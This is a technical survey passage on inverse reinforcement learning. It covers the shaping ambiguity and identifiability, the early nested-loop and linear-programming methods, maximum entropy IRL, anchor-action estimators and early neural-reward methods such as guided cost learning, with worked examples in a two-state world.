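# Scaling inverse reinforcement learning to high-dimensional and offline settings

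## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and why the answer is ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, such that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal under that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. The inverse problem arises when people can demonstrate good behaviour more easily than they can score it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) adds examples outside robotics, such as an economist observing how workers choose between job offers, or a health researcher studying how physicians weigh risk against benefit in treatment decisions.

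*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could work out the coefficients of the cost function it minimises. In classical IRL algorithms, an outer loop proposes a reward, and an inner loop solves a complete reinforcement learning problem to find the behaviour that reward would produce. The inner loop is practical in a small world with known rules but takes too much computation for a robot with continuous joints or a program that takes camera images as input, so most research on scaling IRL tries to avoid or shorten it. Even a perfect method with unlimited data could not fully recover the reward, so these shortcuts should be judged against what such a method could recover.

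### Decisions, rewards and soft-optimal behaviour

A Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decision-making, consists of states s, actions a, a probability P(s'|s,a) for each possible next state s', and a reward r(s,a). A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The discounted sum of rewards is the return, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

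A world with two states, A and B, can illustrate nearly everything in this section. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other one. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that stays in B forever gets a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From A, the best plan is to move to B immediately and stay there, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9.

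The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

For the best plan from A, the occupancy measure puts weight 0.1 on moving from A and 0.9 on staying in B. The return is the average reward under these weights divided by 1 − γ, which here is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, as before. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward r(s,a), including an unknown one.

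An exactly optimal agent will typically use a single action in each state and never any other. People do slip, and under that model a single slip has probability zero, so nobody can fit it to real demonstrations. The usual repair is an entropy bonus. The agent maximises reward plus the entropy of its action choice, a quantity that is largest when all actions are equally likely. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the bonus lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes, and any set of demonstrations then has some positive probability. Three equations describe such an agent:

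Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward plus policy entropy after taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally from then on. The soft value V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values in state s, and it exceeds the true maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The third line is the softmax policy, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. A temperature parameter, set to 1 here, controls how random the agent is. As it goes to zero, the agent becomes optimal. In the two-state world, a soft-optimal expert stays in B about 84 per cent of the time and leaves A about 67 per cent of the time.

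Economists derive the same equations from different assumptions. Their dynamic discrete choice models assume that the agent maximises exactly, but that each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang proves that, with a suitable distribution and scale for the shocks, the two models generate identical data, so an observer cannot tell whether a person is making random mistakes or acting on momentary reasons that the observer cannot see.

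Computing Q for a known reward means applying the soft Bellman equation repeatedly, starting from any guess. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and about 460 with γ = 0.99. Each round updates every state using the transition probabilities, and the inner loop repeats the whole computation for each candidate reward.

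### Two aims that need different things

In an IRL problem, the analyst has recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions, called demonstrations, but doesn't know the reward r. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell named two uses for recovering r: acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

Reproducing the expert's behaviour is less demanding than recovering the true reward. If a learner's occupancy measure matches the expert's, the learner gets the same expected return as the expert, whatever the true reward is. The reward used in such a method can therefore be badly wrong, provided that it leads to the right policy.

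The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to predict or guide behaviour in a new setting. Cao and colleagues connect this aim to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasting models, which holds that people's decision rules change when the regime around them changes. A forecaster who has learned only those rules will make wrong predictions under a new regime, and so needs to know the underlying preferences. An engineer faces the same problem when using a recovered reward to train a different robot, or the same robot on a different floor.

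*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when ambiguity about the reward is harmless. It is harmless for a given purpose if every reward consistent with the data leads to the same result. Ambiguity that is harmless for imitation can therefore still make forecasts badly wrong.

### The shaping ambiguity

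Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')].

The new reward adds Φ of the agent's current state and subtracts the discounted Φ of its next state. In the discounted sum along any trajectory, these terms cancel except for Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

The proof for a soft-optimal agent takes a few lines. Guess that the new soft Q-function is Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state adds that number to their log-sum-exp, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Put this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃:

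r̃(s,a) + γ E[Ṽ(s')] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')] + γ E[V(s')] + γ E[Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

The terms in Φ(s') cancel, so the guess satisfies the equation, and it is the only solution. The new policy is therefore exp(Q̃ − Ṽ) = exp(Q − V), which is the old policy.

The converse also holds, so shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in this model. Taking logarithms of the softmax policy gives log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s). If two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, the left-hand side is the same for both, so subtracting one equation from the other shows that the rewards differ by exactly a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Cao and colleagues state the result as follows: for any value function, exactly one reward has that value function and produces the observed policy. They also point out that, with n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries but the action probabilities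 supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n entries free.

More data does not resolve the ambiguity, because the argument assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Ng and colleagues introduced shaping in 1999 as a way to change a reward while guaranteeing that the optimal policies stay the same. Kang credits the identification result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002.

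The reward is even more ambiguous when the expert is exactly optimal, because the observer sees which action is best but not by how much. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it explains any demonstration. The soft-optimal model avoids these problems by inferring differences in Q-values from how often the expert chooses each action. An action chosen twice as often as another has a Q-value higher by log 2. This precision comes from the assumed form of the expert's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrations rarely fit such a model perfectly, and where the fit is poor, the more precise answer may be badly wrong.

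### When a shaped reward fails

We apply shaping to the two-state world with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Each value below is for taking the action once and then acting optimally, without the entropy bonus.

| State and action | Next state | True reward | True value | Shaped reward | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| A, move | B | 0 | 9 | −9 | 9 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
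| B, move | A | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | 18.1 |

The shaped reward is very different from the true one. It is negative for moving to B and five times as large for leaving B as for staying there. Yet both values in A are unchanged, both values in B are 10 higher, and the best action in each state is the same. A soft-optimal expert would also behave identically under the two rewards, choosing actions with the same probabilities of 84 and 67 per cent.

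Now suppose that a door jams and "move" stops working in B, so an agent that tries it stays there. Under the true reward, staying in B forever is still worth 10, and trying to move forever is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, the agent collects 10 for each attempt to move, which is worth 100 over time, against 20 for staying. It will therefore keep trying to move indefinitely and earn no true reward. The 10 points were meant to offset the loss of a valuable state, but with the door jammed, the agent collects them without leaving that state.

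Fu and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that shaped rewards can speed up learning in the original environment but fail to produce optimal behaviour when the dynamics change.

The example depends on the learner storing a single number for each state and action. If the reward also depended on the next state, the shaping term would be Φ(s) − γΦ(s'), and a failed move would score 10 − 9 = 1. Trying to move forever would then be worth 10 and staying would be worth 20, so the agent would correctly stay. Shaping in this form is safe in every environment. But such rewards are ambiguous in another way, because trying to move from B never left the expert in B in the original environment, and the demonstrations are therefore consistent with any reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition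 probabilities differ between the old and new environments, one can choose any expected rewards in the new environment and find a reward function that produces them while fitting the old data perfectly.

Information from outside the original demonstrations can remove the ambiguity, such as an anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows in every state, or a second set of demonstrations from an environment with different dynamics.

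### Learning from a limited record

All of this supposed perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. Real demonstrations are finite, and they come from wherever the expert happened to go.

The simplest use of expert demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's action from the state. It needs no reward, dynamics model or inner loop, so it is the baseline for judging whether an IRL method justifies its added complexity. A cloned policy copies the expert's action in each state but doesn't capture the reason for it, so it can't be used to work out a new action when the environment changes.

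Online methods act in the environment, or a simulator of it, during training, so they can test where a candidate policy leads. Offline methods have only a fixed log, typically of states, actions and next states without rewards. In hospitals and on roads, trying out half-trained policies is unacceptable, so the log may be the only data available.

Coverage is the extent to which the log includes the states and actions that matter. Gleave and Toyer point out that many rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to different behavior only in states the expert never visited. Suppose an exactly optimal expert starts in B and never leaves. A reward of 5 for staying in A fits the demonstrations if moving out of B has a reward of −40, because leaving is then worth −40 + 0.9 × 50 = 5, less than the 10 from staying in B. An agent that starts in A with this reward will never go to B.

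Distribution shift is the mismatch between the states in the data and those that the learned policy reaches. A driving policy cloned from demonstrations, with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in a hundred steps. An error can put it in a state that no demonstration covers, where it has no example to copy. An early case was ALVINN, a neural network that learned in the 1980s to steer a van from recordings of human drivers. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of returning to it. A learner with a reward and a reliable model of the road could plan its way back, but offline it must learn both the reward and the model from the same limited recordings.

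### What a large-scale method may give up

A method for large state spaces or fixed logs can give up three things. It can give up the exact inner solution and update the reward using a partly trained policy, but then the equations above hold only approximately, and errors in the policy cause errors in the reward. It can give up an explicit reward and return only a policy or a soft Q-function. A Q-function still determines a reward through r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], but computing that reward requires the transition probabilities, and the shaping ambiguity remains. It can also give up interaction with the environment, but then it gets no new data to correct its estimates for states outside the log.

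## 1987 to 2013: Solving a control problem for every candidate reward

The earliest methods for inferring rewards solved the whole control problem to numerical precision for each candidate reward. This was possible because researchers picked problems with small or very regular state spaces. This nested loop first appeared in economics, before anyone used the name "inverse reinforcement learning".

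### Rust's nested fixed point

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or install a rebuilt one. Rust used about ten years of monthly mileages and replacement dates to look for the costs that would make those decisions optimal. He called this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which starts from the costs and derives the replacement policy.

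The state is the mileage x since the last replacement. Keeping the engine costs c(x), which covers maintenance and passengers' ill will after a breakdown. Replacing it costs a fixed amount RC and returns the mileage to zero. Someone who minimised these costs exactly would replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300. Rust therefore used a dynamic discrete choice model, in which the random shocks represent factors such as a shortage of free service bays. With these shocks, Zurcher's decisions follow the soft Bellman equation and the softmax policy.

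Rust divided mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles and first estimated how quickly buses move up through the bins, which takes only counting. He then searched for the costs using two nested routines. The outer routine, a hill climber, tries values for RC and the parameters of c. The inner routine solves the soft Bellman equation for those values, which gives the probability of each decision Zurcher made. The outer routine then adjusts the values to make the whole record more probable. Rust called this the nested fixed point algorithm.

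On an IBM PC, one inner solution took about 60 seconds and one full evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes. Rust used a discount factor of 0.9999, at which plain repeated sweeps would need about 69,000 rounds to cut the error a thousandfold. He instead used a Newton method that converged in two iterations, each of which solved a system of 90 linear equations. The work needed to solve a general linear system grows with the cube of the number of equations, so this method suits 90 states much better than millions.

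The bus data also show how much a recovered reward can depend on the assumed discount factor. Rust estimated the model a second time with a discount factor of zero, as if Zurcher cared only about the current month. On 8,156 monthly observations, the estimated rise in operating cost per mile was 27 times as large as in the forward-looking model. The forward-looking model fit better, but by only 6.4 units of log-likelihood in a total of about 6,055.

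### Linear programmes for a known policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with an easier case, in which the analyst knows the expert's entire policy and the expert is exactly optimal. No inner loop is necessary here. If the reward depends only on the state, the values of the expert's policy are a linear function of the rewards:

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π holds the transition probabilities under the expert's policy. The policy is optimal when no other action leads to a better expected next state:

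(P_π − P_a) V ≥ 0 for every action a.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from the Bellman equation for an exactly optimal agent. Substituting the formula for V turns the condition into one linear inequality on R for each state and action, and a standard linear programming solver can solve these inequalities.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. Their programme maximises the margin by which the expert's actions beat the alternatives. As course slides from Brown University (2024) explain, this alone would let the rewards grow without limit, so the programme also bounds them and subtracts a penalty proportional to their absolute size to favour rewards that are zero in most states.

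In the two-state world, the expert's behaviour determines only which state is better, while this rule's bound and penalty determine the reward values. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and that the expert moves from A to B and then stays there. The inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). With rewards between −1 and 1 and a small penalty, the programme returns R(B) = 1 and R(A) = −1. With a penalty weight above 2, it returns zero for both.

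For large or continuous state spaces, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features and imposed the inequalities only at a sample of states. There may be no weighting of the features that makes the expert exactly optimal, so they allowed violations of the inequalities but penalized them.

The inner loop is needed again when the analyst has only sampled trajectories, because the analyst can't compare the expert's action with every alternative in every state. Ng and Russell's algorithm for this case keeps a list of policies and finds a reward under which the expert outperforms all of them. It then computes the optimal policy for that reward, adds it to the list and repeats. The Brown slides describe the original algorithm as an important first step but not very practical.

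### Matching feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but dropped the aim of finding the true reward. They assumed that the reward is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w holds unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In their driving simulation, the features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

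Define the feature expectations of a policy as its expected discounted feature counts:

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]

The policy's return is then w·μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the two policies' returns differ by at most ε for every permitted w, including the true one.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If the margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it solves the reinforcement learning problem for those weights, computes the new policy's feature expectations and searches for weights again. It returns the policies it found. A designer can pick one by inspection or have the agent choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's.

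Abbeel and Ng proved that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories are enough to reach accuracy ε with failure probability δ, where k is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, so a richer environment need not require more demonstrations if the features stay the same, although solving the control problem for each candidate reward takes more computation. Their bound on the number of iterations is very loose. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and an error of 1 on returns that can reach 100, it allows several million iterations, yet they plotted convergence on a 128 by 128 grid over only 30 iterations.

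In the grid experiments, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than direct imitation needed. In the driving simulator, one of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The method ran for 30 iterations per style, each of which required solving a discretised driving problem, and the chosen policies looked like the demonstrations. The weights generally made intuitive sense, such as a penalty for collisions in the polite style, but Abbeel and Ng stressed that their theory guarantees nothing about them. They also couldn't score the driving policies against a true reward, because the simulator had none.

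### Maximum entropy and its gradient

Many different policies can have the same feature expectations, and nothing in feature matching picks one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the most random distribution over paths that still matches the expert's feature counts. In an environment without random transitions, this distribution has a simple form. If f_ζ is the sum of the features along a path ζ, and θ holds the reward weights, then

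P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ exp(θ·f_ζ).

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely.

The analyst fits θ by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Let f̃ be the average feature count in the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ).

The gradient of the first term is f̃. For the second, differentiate the logarithm:

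∇ log Z(θ) = Σ_ζ f_ζ exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ) = Σ_ζ P(ζ|θ) f_ζ.

This is the average feature count of paths drawn from the model, so

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ|θ) f_ζ = f̃ − Σ_s D_s f_s,

where D_s is the expected number of visits to state s under the current reward and f_s holds the features of that state. The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the current policy's feature counts. When the two agree, the gradient is zero, and because L is concave in this setting, no better solution exists elsewhere.

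The analyst computes f̃ once, by counting. The visits D_s depend on how an agent would behave under the current θ, so they change with every update, and summing over paths directly is hopeless because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues compute D_s in two passes. The backward pass starts from the end of the horizon and works out, for each state, the total weight Z_s of all paths that begin there. Without random transitions, the logarithms of these weights satisfy

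log Z_s = log Σ_a exp(r(s) + log Z_{s'}),

which is the soft Bellman equation without discounting, with log Z_s as the soft value. The backward pass therefore solves the control problem for the current reward. The forward pass runs the resulting policy from the starting state and adds up the visits.

The same calculation with discounted counts can be done by hand in the two-state world. Suppose the agent starts in A and the only feature marks each step on which it stays in B, so that the true weight is θ = 1. The soft-optimal expert has a discounted count of 6.0. At θ = 0 the model chooses actions at random and its count is 2.25, so the gradient is about 3.8 and the weight should rise. After a step to θ = 0.5, the old count no longer applies because the policy has changed, and the analyst has to solve the soft Bellman equation again. The new count is 3.9 and the gradient is 2.1. The gradient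 reaches zero at θ = 1.

For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues assumed in 2008 that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and weighted each path by its probability as well as its reward. This approximation partly treats random outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with soft value 10 or one with soft value 0. The soft Bellman equation uses the average, 5, while the 2008 approximation uses log(½e¹⁰ + ½), about 9.3. The later maximum causal entropy version removes the error by averaging the soft values directly.

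Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a problem without random transitions. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. The reward had 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route.

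The closest competing model, at 77.3 per cent, made the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its optimal value. Its route probabilities therefore depend on where roads fork. If three equally good routes join two places and two of them share their first road, it gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, while the maximum entropy model gives each a third. The models differed more in the probabilities they assigned than in their single best guesses, with an average log-probability per path of −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the competing model.

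The loop can handle hundreds of thousands of states when the problem has the right structure, as it does for the road network. An intersection has only a few exits, the outcome of each turn is certain, and the analyst already has a map. Even so, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model on a restricted class of reasonably good paths to save time.

### What one reward update costs

A robot's state is usually continuous, unlike a discrete set of intersections on a map. Applying the exact methods usually means dividing each continuous dimension into bins, so the number of states is the number of bins raised to the power of the number of dimensions. For example, a problem might have 5 actions, 50 bins per dimension and γ = 0.99. Reducing the error to 0.001 of its initial size would take log(0.001)/log(0.99), or about 690, sweeps of the soft Bellman equation. A backup is one application of the equation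 to one state-action pair.

| State dimensions | States | Backups per sweep | Backups per reward update | Time at a billion backups per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 9 million | 0.009 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 31 million | 2 × 10^10 | 22 seconds |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 7.8 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^13 | 15 hours |

The positions and velocities of just three joints make up six dimensions. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments used thirty reward updates. That many updates would take about 19 days here, and one table of Q-values would fill about 600 gigabytes.

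The calculation assumes sparse transitions: each action leads to only a few possible next states, so each backup takes a small, fixed number of operations. If every state could follow every other, each backup would sum over all states, and even the two-dimensional problem would need about 2 × 10^10 operations. The calculation also assumes that each sweep covers all states. Starting from the solution for the previous reward reduces the number of sweeps, and skipping states that no sensible policy visits reduces the number of backups, but each added dimension still multiplies the number of grid states by 50.

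An agent can instead learn the inner policy by trial and error, without a grid. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, the number of interactions this requires grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Reading values from choice frequencies

Economists found a way to avoid the loop in 1993. Hotz and Miller noticed that the expert has already solved the control problem, and that the solution is visible in how often the expert chooses each action. Take the logarithm of the softmax policy for two actions in the same state and subtract:

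log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The value V(s) cancels, so an expert in the two-state world who stays in B on 84 of 100 visits must have a Q-value for staying about 1.7 higher than for moving. The analyst gets this number by counting, without proposing a reward or solving for a policy.

Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that an anchor action removes the remaining shaping ambiguity. In each state s, the anchor is an action a_s whose reward the analyst knows to be zero. Any other known reward works equally well after an adjustment. Kang gives the argument in three steps.

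1. Choice frequencies give the difference between every action's Q-value and the anchor's, through the Hotz–Miller formula.

2. The softmax policy gives the anchor's Q-value as V(s) + log π(a_s|s). The soft Bellman equation gives it as γE[V(s')], because the anchor's own reward is zero. Setting the two equal produces an equation with V as the only unknown:

   V(s) = −log π(a_s|s) + γ E[V(s') | s, a_s].

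   It has exactly one solution, for the same reason that the soft Bellman equation does, and it is linear in V.

3. With V in hand, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every action, and the reward follows from r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

Moving is a valid anchor in the two-state world because its reward is zero in both states. The expert moves from A with probability 0.665 and from B with probability 0.156. Step 2 becomes V(A) = 0.41 + 0.9V(B) and V(B) = 1.86 + 0.9V(A), which gives V(A) ≈ 10.9 and V(B) ≈ 11.7. Step 3 returns a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for staying in A, matching the true rewards.

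The analyst solves one linear problem in total, whereas Rust's algorithm solves a control problem for each candidate reward. The linear problem still covers every state, so it still grows with the grid. The method also requires transition probabilities for the anchor action in step 2 and for every action in step 3. An analyst with only a log has to estimate them, even for actions the expert rarely took. Rare actions also make the Q-value estimates in step 1 unreliable. Seeing an action once instead of twice in a thousand visits lowers its estimated Q-value by 0.7, and an action with no observations has an estimated Q-value of minus infinity.

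Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it fixes the location of the reward without restricting which preferences the model can represent. This is true for fitting the data, but a false anchor can still produce false rewards. Suppose the analyst assumes that staying, rather than moving, has a reward of zero in both states. The same three steps then give a reward of 9 for moving from A to B and −10 for moving from B to A. This reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly because it is a shaped version of the true one, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10.

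Kang gives Rust's engine replacement as an example of an anchor with a known cost, although Rust estimated that cost. Rust's model instead resolves the ambiguity by assuming that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine has zero operating cost. Both kinds of assumption come from knowledge of the problem, and neither can be tested from the choices alone. Estimators from 2025 onwards use anchor actions again, with neural networks instead of tables.

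### Learning values first, and learning from a batch

Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010), avoided solving a control problem for every candidate reward by changing the model of the agent. Their agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly instead of picking from a list of actions. It incurs a cost that grows as these probabilities depart from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system would move without control. If v(s) is the optimal cost still to come from state s, and p(s'|s) is the passive dynamics, the agent moves to s' with a probability proportional to p(s'|s) exp(−v(s')). The analyst can fit v directly to observed pairs of successive states, then compute the cost of each state from a formula.

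When v is a weighted sum of known features, the fitting problem is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a poor local solution. The method needs the passive dynamics but no record of the expert's actions. Its main restriction is that it assumes the agent can freely reshape the next-state probabilities, which many systems don't allow.

Methods that learn values first are also somewhat less able to combine data. Swamy and colleagues argue that a value function contains information about the dynamics, which the analyst must learn and then remove to get a reward. They doubt that such methods give consistent rewards when the demonstrations come from environments with different dynamics. In the taxi study, for example, Ziebart and colleagues learned a single set of reward weights from thousands of trips to different destinations, whereas a value function for reaching the airport does not apply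 to a trip to the station.

Klein, Geist, Pietquin and colleagues worked instead on the requirement for a simulator. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs the feature expectations of each new policy, which normally means running it. In *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), Klein, Geist and Pietquin used the fact that feature expectations obey a Bellman equation of their own, with the features in place of the reward:

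μ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[μ(s',π(s'))].

They could therefore estimate μ from a fixed log by least squares, as one estimates a value function. The method assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that a second set of features can approximate μ well enough. The log must also contain transitions relevant to the candidate policies, not only the expert's. The method still uses the nested loop but runs it on recorded data.

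Their *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012), written with Piot, also removes the loop. It estimates μ only for the expert's policy, then trains a classifier to rank the expert's action highest, scoring each action by θ·μ(s,a). The learned θ gives the reward weights, because θ·μ(s,a) is the value of taking action a and then following the expert. The reward must again be linear in known features. The method can work from expert trajectories alone, but it then needs a heuristic to supply μ for actions the expert never took.

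The same group dropped the linear reward in *A Cascaded Supervised Learning Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013). A classifier first learns a score q(s,a) for each action from the demonstrations. The method treats this score as a Q-function and computes a reward for each recorded transition as q(s,a) − γ max q(s',·), where the maximum is over actions in the next state s'. A regression then extends these rewards to other states and actions. The method works with any classifier that produces scores and any regression method, so the features can be as flexible as the analyst likes. With expert data alone, it again needs a heuristic to assign low rewards to actions missing from the data.

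The group proved that the expert is nearly optimal under the reward returned by both loop-free methods, but a reward of zero everywhere would also satisfy this guarantee. The 2013 method also has the shaping ambiguity. Without an anchor, its reward depends on which of many equivalent sets of scores the classifier learned.

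## 2015 to 2018: Neural rewards and adversarial training

Most early algorithms fitted weights to hand-chosen features. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, mention a table-tennis study whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. A neural network can learn its own features from the raw state, but it does not reduce the computation the inner loop needs. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers first used networks to represent the reward within the existing loop, then shortened the inner loop until each reward update was paired with only a small policy improvement.

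### A reward network with exact planning

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs its reward. The gradient from maximum entropy IRL carries over by the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s)) ∂r(s)/∂θ

Here θ denotes the network's weights, μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrations visit state s, and μ_θ(s) is how often a soft-optimal agent would visit it under the current reward. The difference between the two frequencies is the error at state s, and backpropagation converts these errors into changes to the weights. For a network with one linear layer, the formula reduces to the expert's feature counts minus the model's.

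Binaryworld, one of the test problems, shows why a network helps. Each cell in a grid is red or blue, and a cell's reward depends on how many of the nine cells in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood are blue. Four blue cells give a positive reward, five give a negative one, and any other number gives zero. A weighted sum of the nine colours can't represent this, because turning a given cell blue always changes the sum by the same amount. The network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, although 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions were random. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar rewards, needed more demonstrations. On a second problem, Objectworld, the Gaussian process did better with few demonstrations, and the network caught up as more were added.

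The inner loop required as much computation as before. Objectworld has 32 by 32 cells and five actions, and for every change to the network's weights, the algorithm solved the soft Bellman equation over the whole grid and then computed the expected visits. With a network, the likelihood is also no longer concave in the weights, so a point with zero gradient may be only a local optimum.

### Estimating the normalising constant from samples

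A robot arm with continuous joints has no practical grid to plan on. The difficulty lies in Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories, which the likelihood of every demonstration depends on. Finn and colleagues estimated Z from sampled trajectories. They worked with costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of rewards, their objective is

L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i R(τ_i) − log[(1/M) Σ_j exp(R(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)].

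R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ under the current network. The first sum covers the N demonstrations, and the second covers M sampled trajectories. Dividing by q(τ), the probability that the sampler produces τ, corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others, a technique called importance sampling.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the sampler. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with a reward of 0, so that Z is about 23,000. A hundred samples drawn uniformly will miss the good trajectory nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then 1,000. If they include it once, the estimate is about 221,000. A sampler that chooses trajectories in proportion to exp(R) gives the exact value of Z from a single sample. But in an environment without random transitions, this sampler is the soft-optimal policy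 for the current reward, which is what the inner loop computed.

Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampler and the reward together:

1. The robot runs its current controller a few times and adds the trajectories to a pool.
2. The algorithm updates the reward network on the demonstrations and the whole pool.
3. It improves the controller for the new reward, with a limit on how far the controller may change.

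The third step fits linear models of the dynamics around recent trajectories, so the method needs no dynamics model in advance. Earlier sampling methods used a fixed sampler, and drawing more samples generally didn't improve their results in the simulated comparisons.

A flexible network can learn a reward that fits a few demonstrations but is useless elsewhere. Finn and colleagues added one penalty for abrupt changes in the reward's slope along a trajectory and another for rewards that did not rise steadily during each demonstration. They also added the demonstrations to the sample pool when batches were small, because the objective otherwise often became unbounded.

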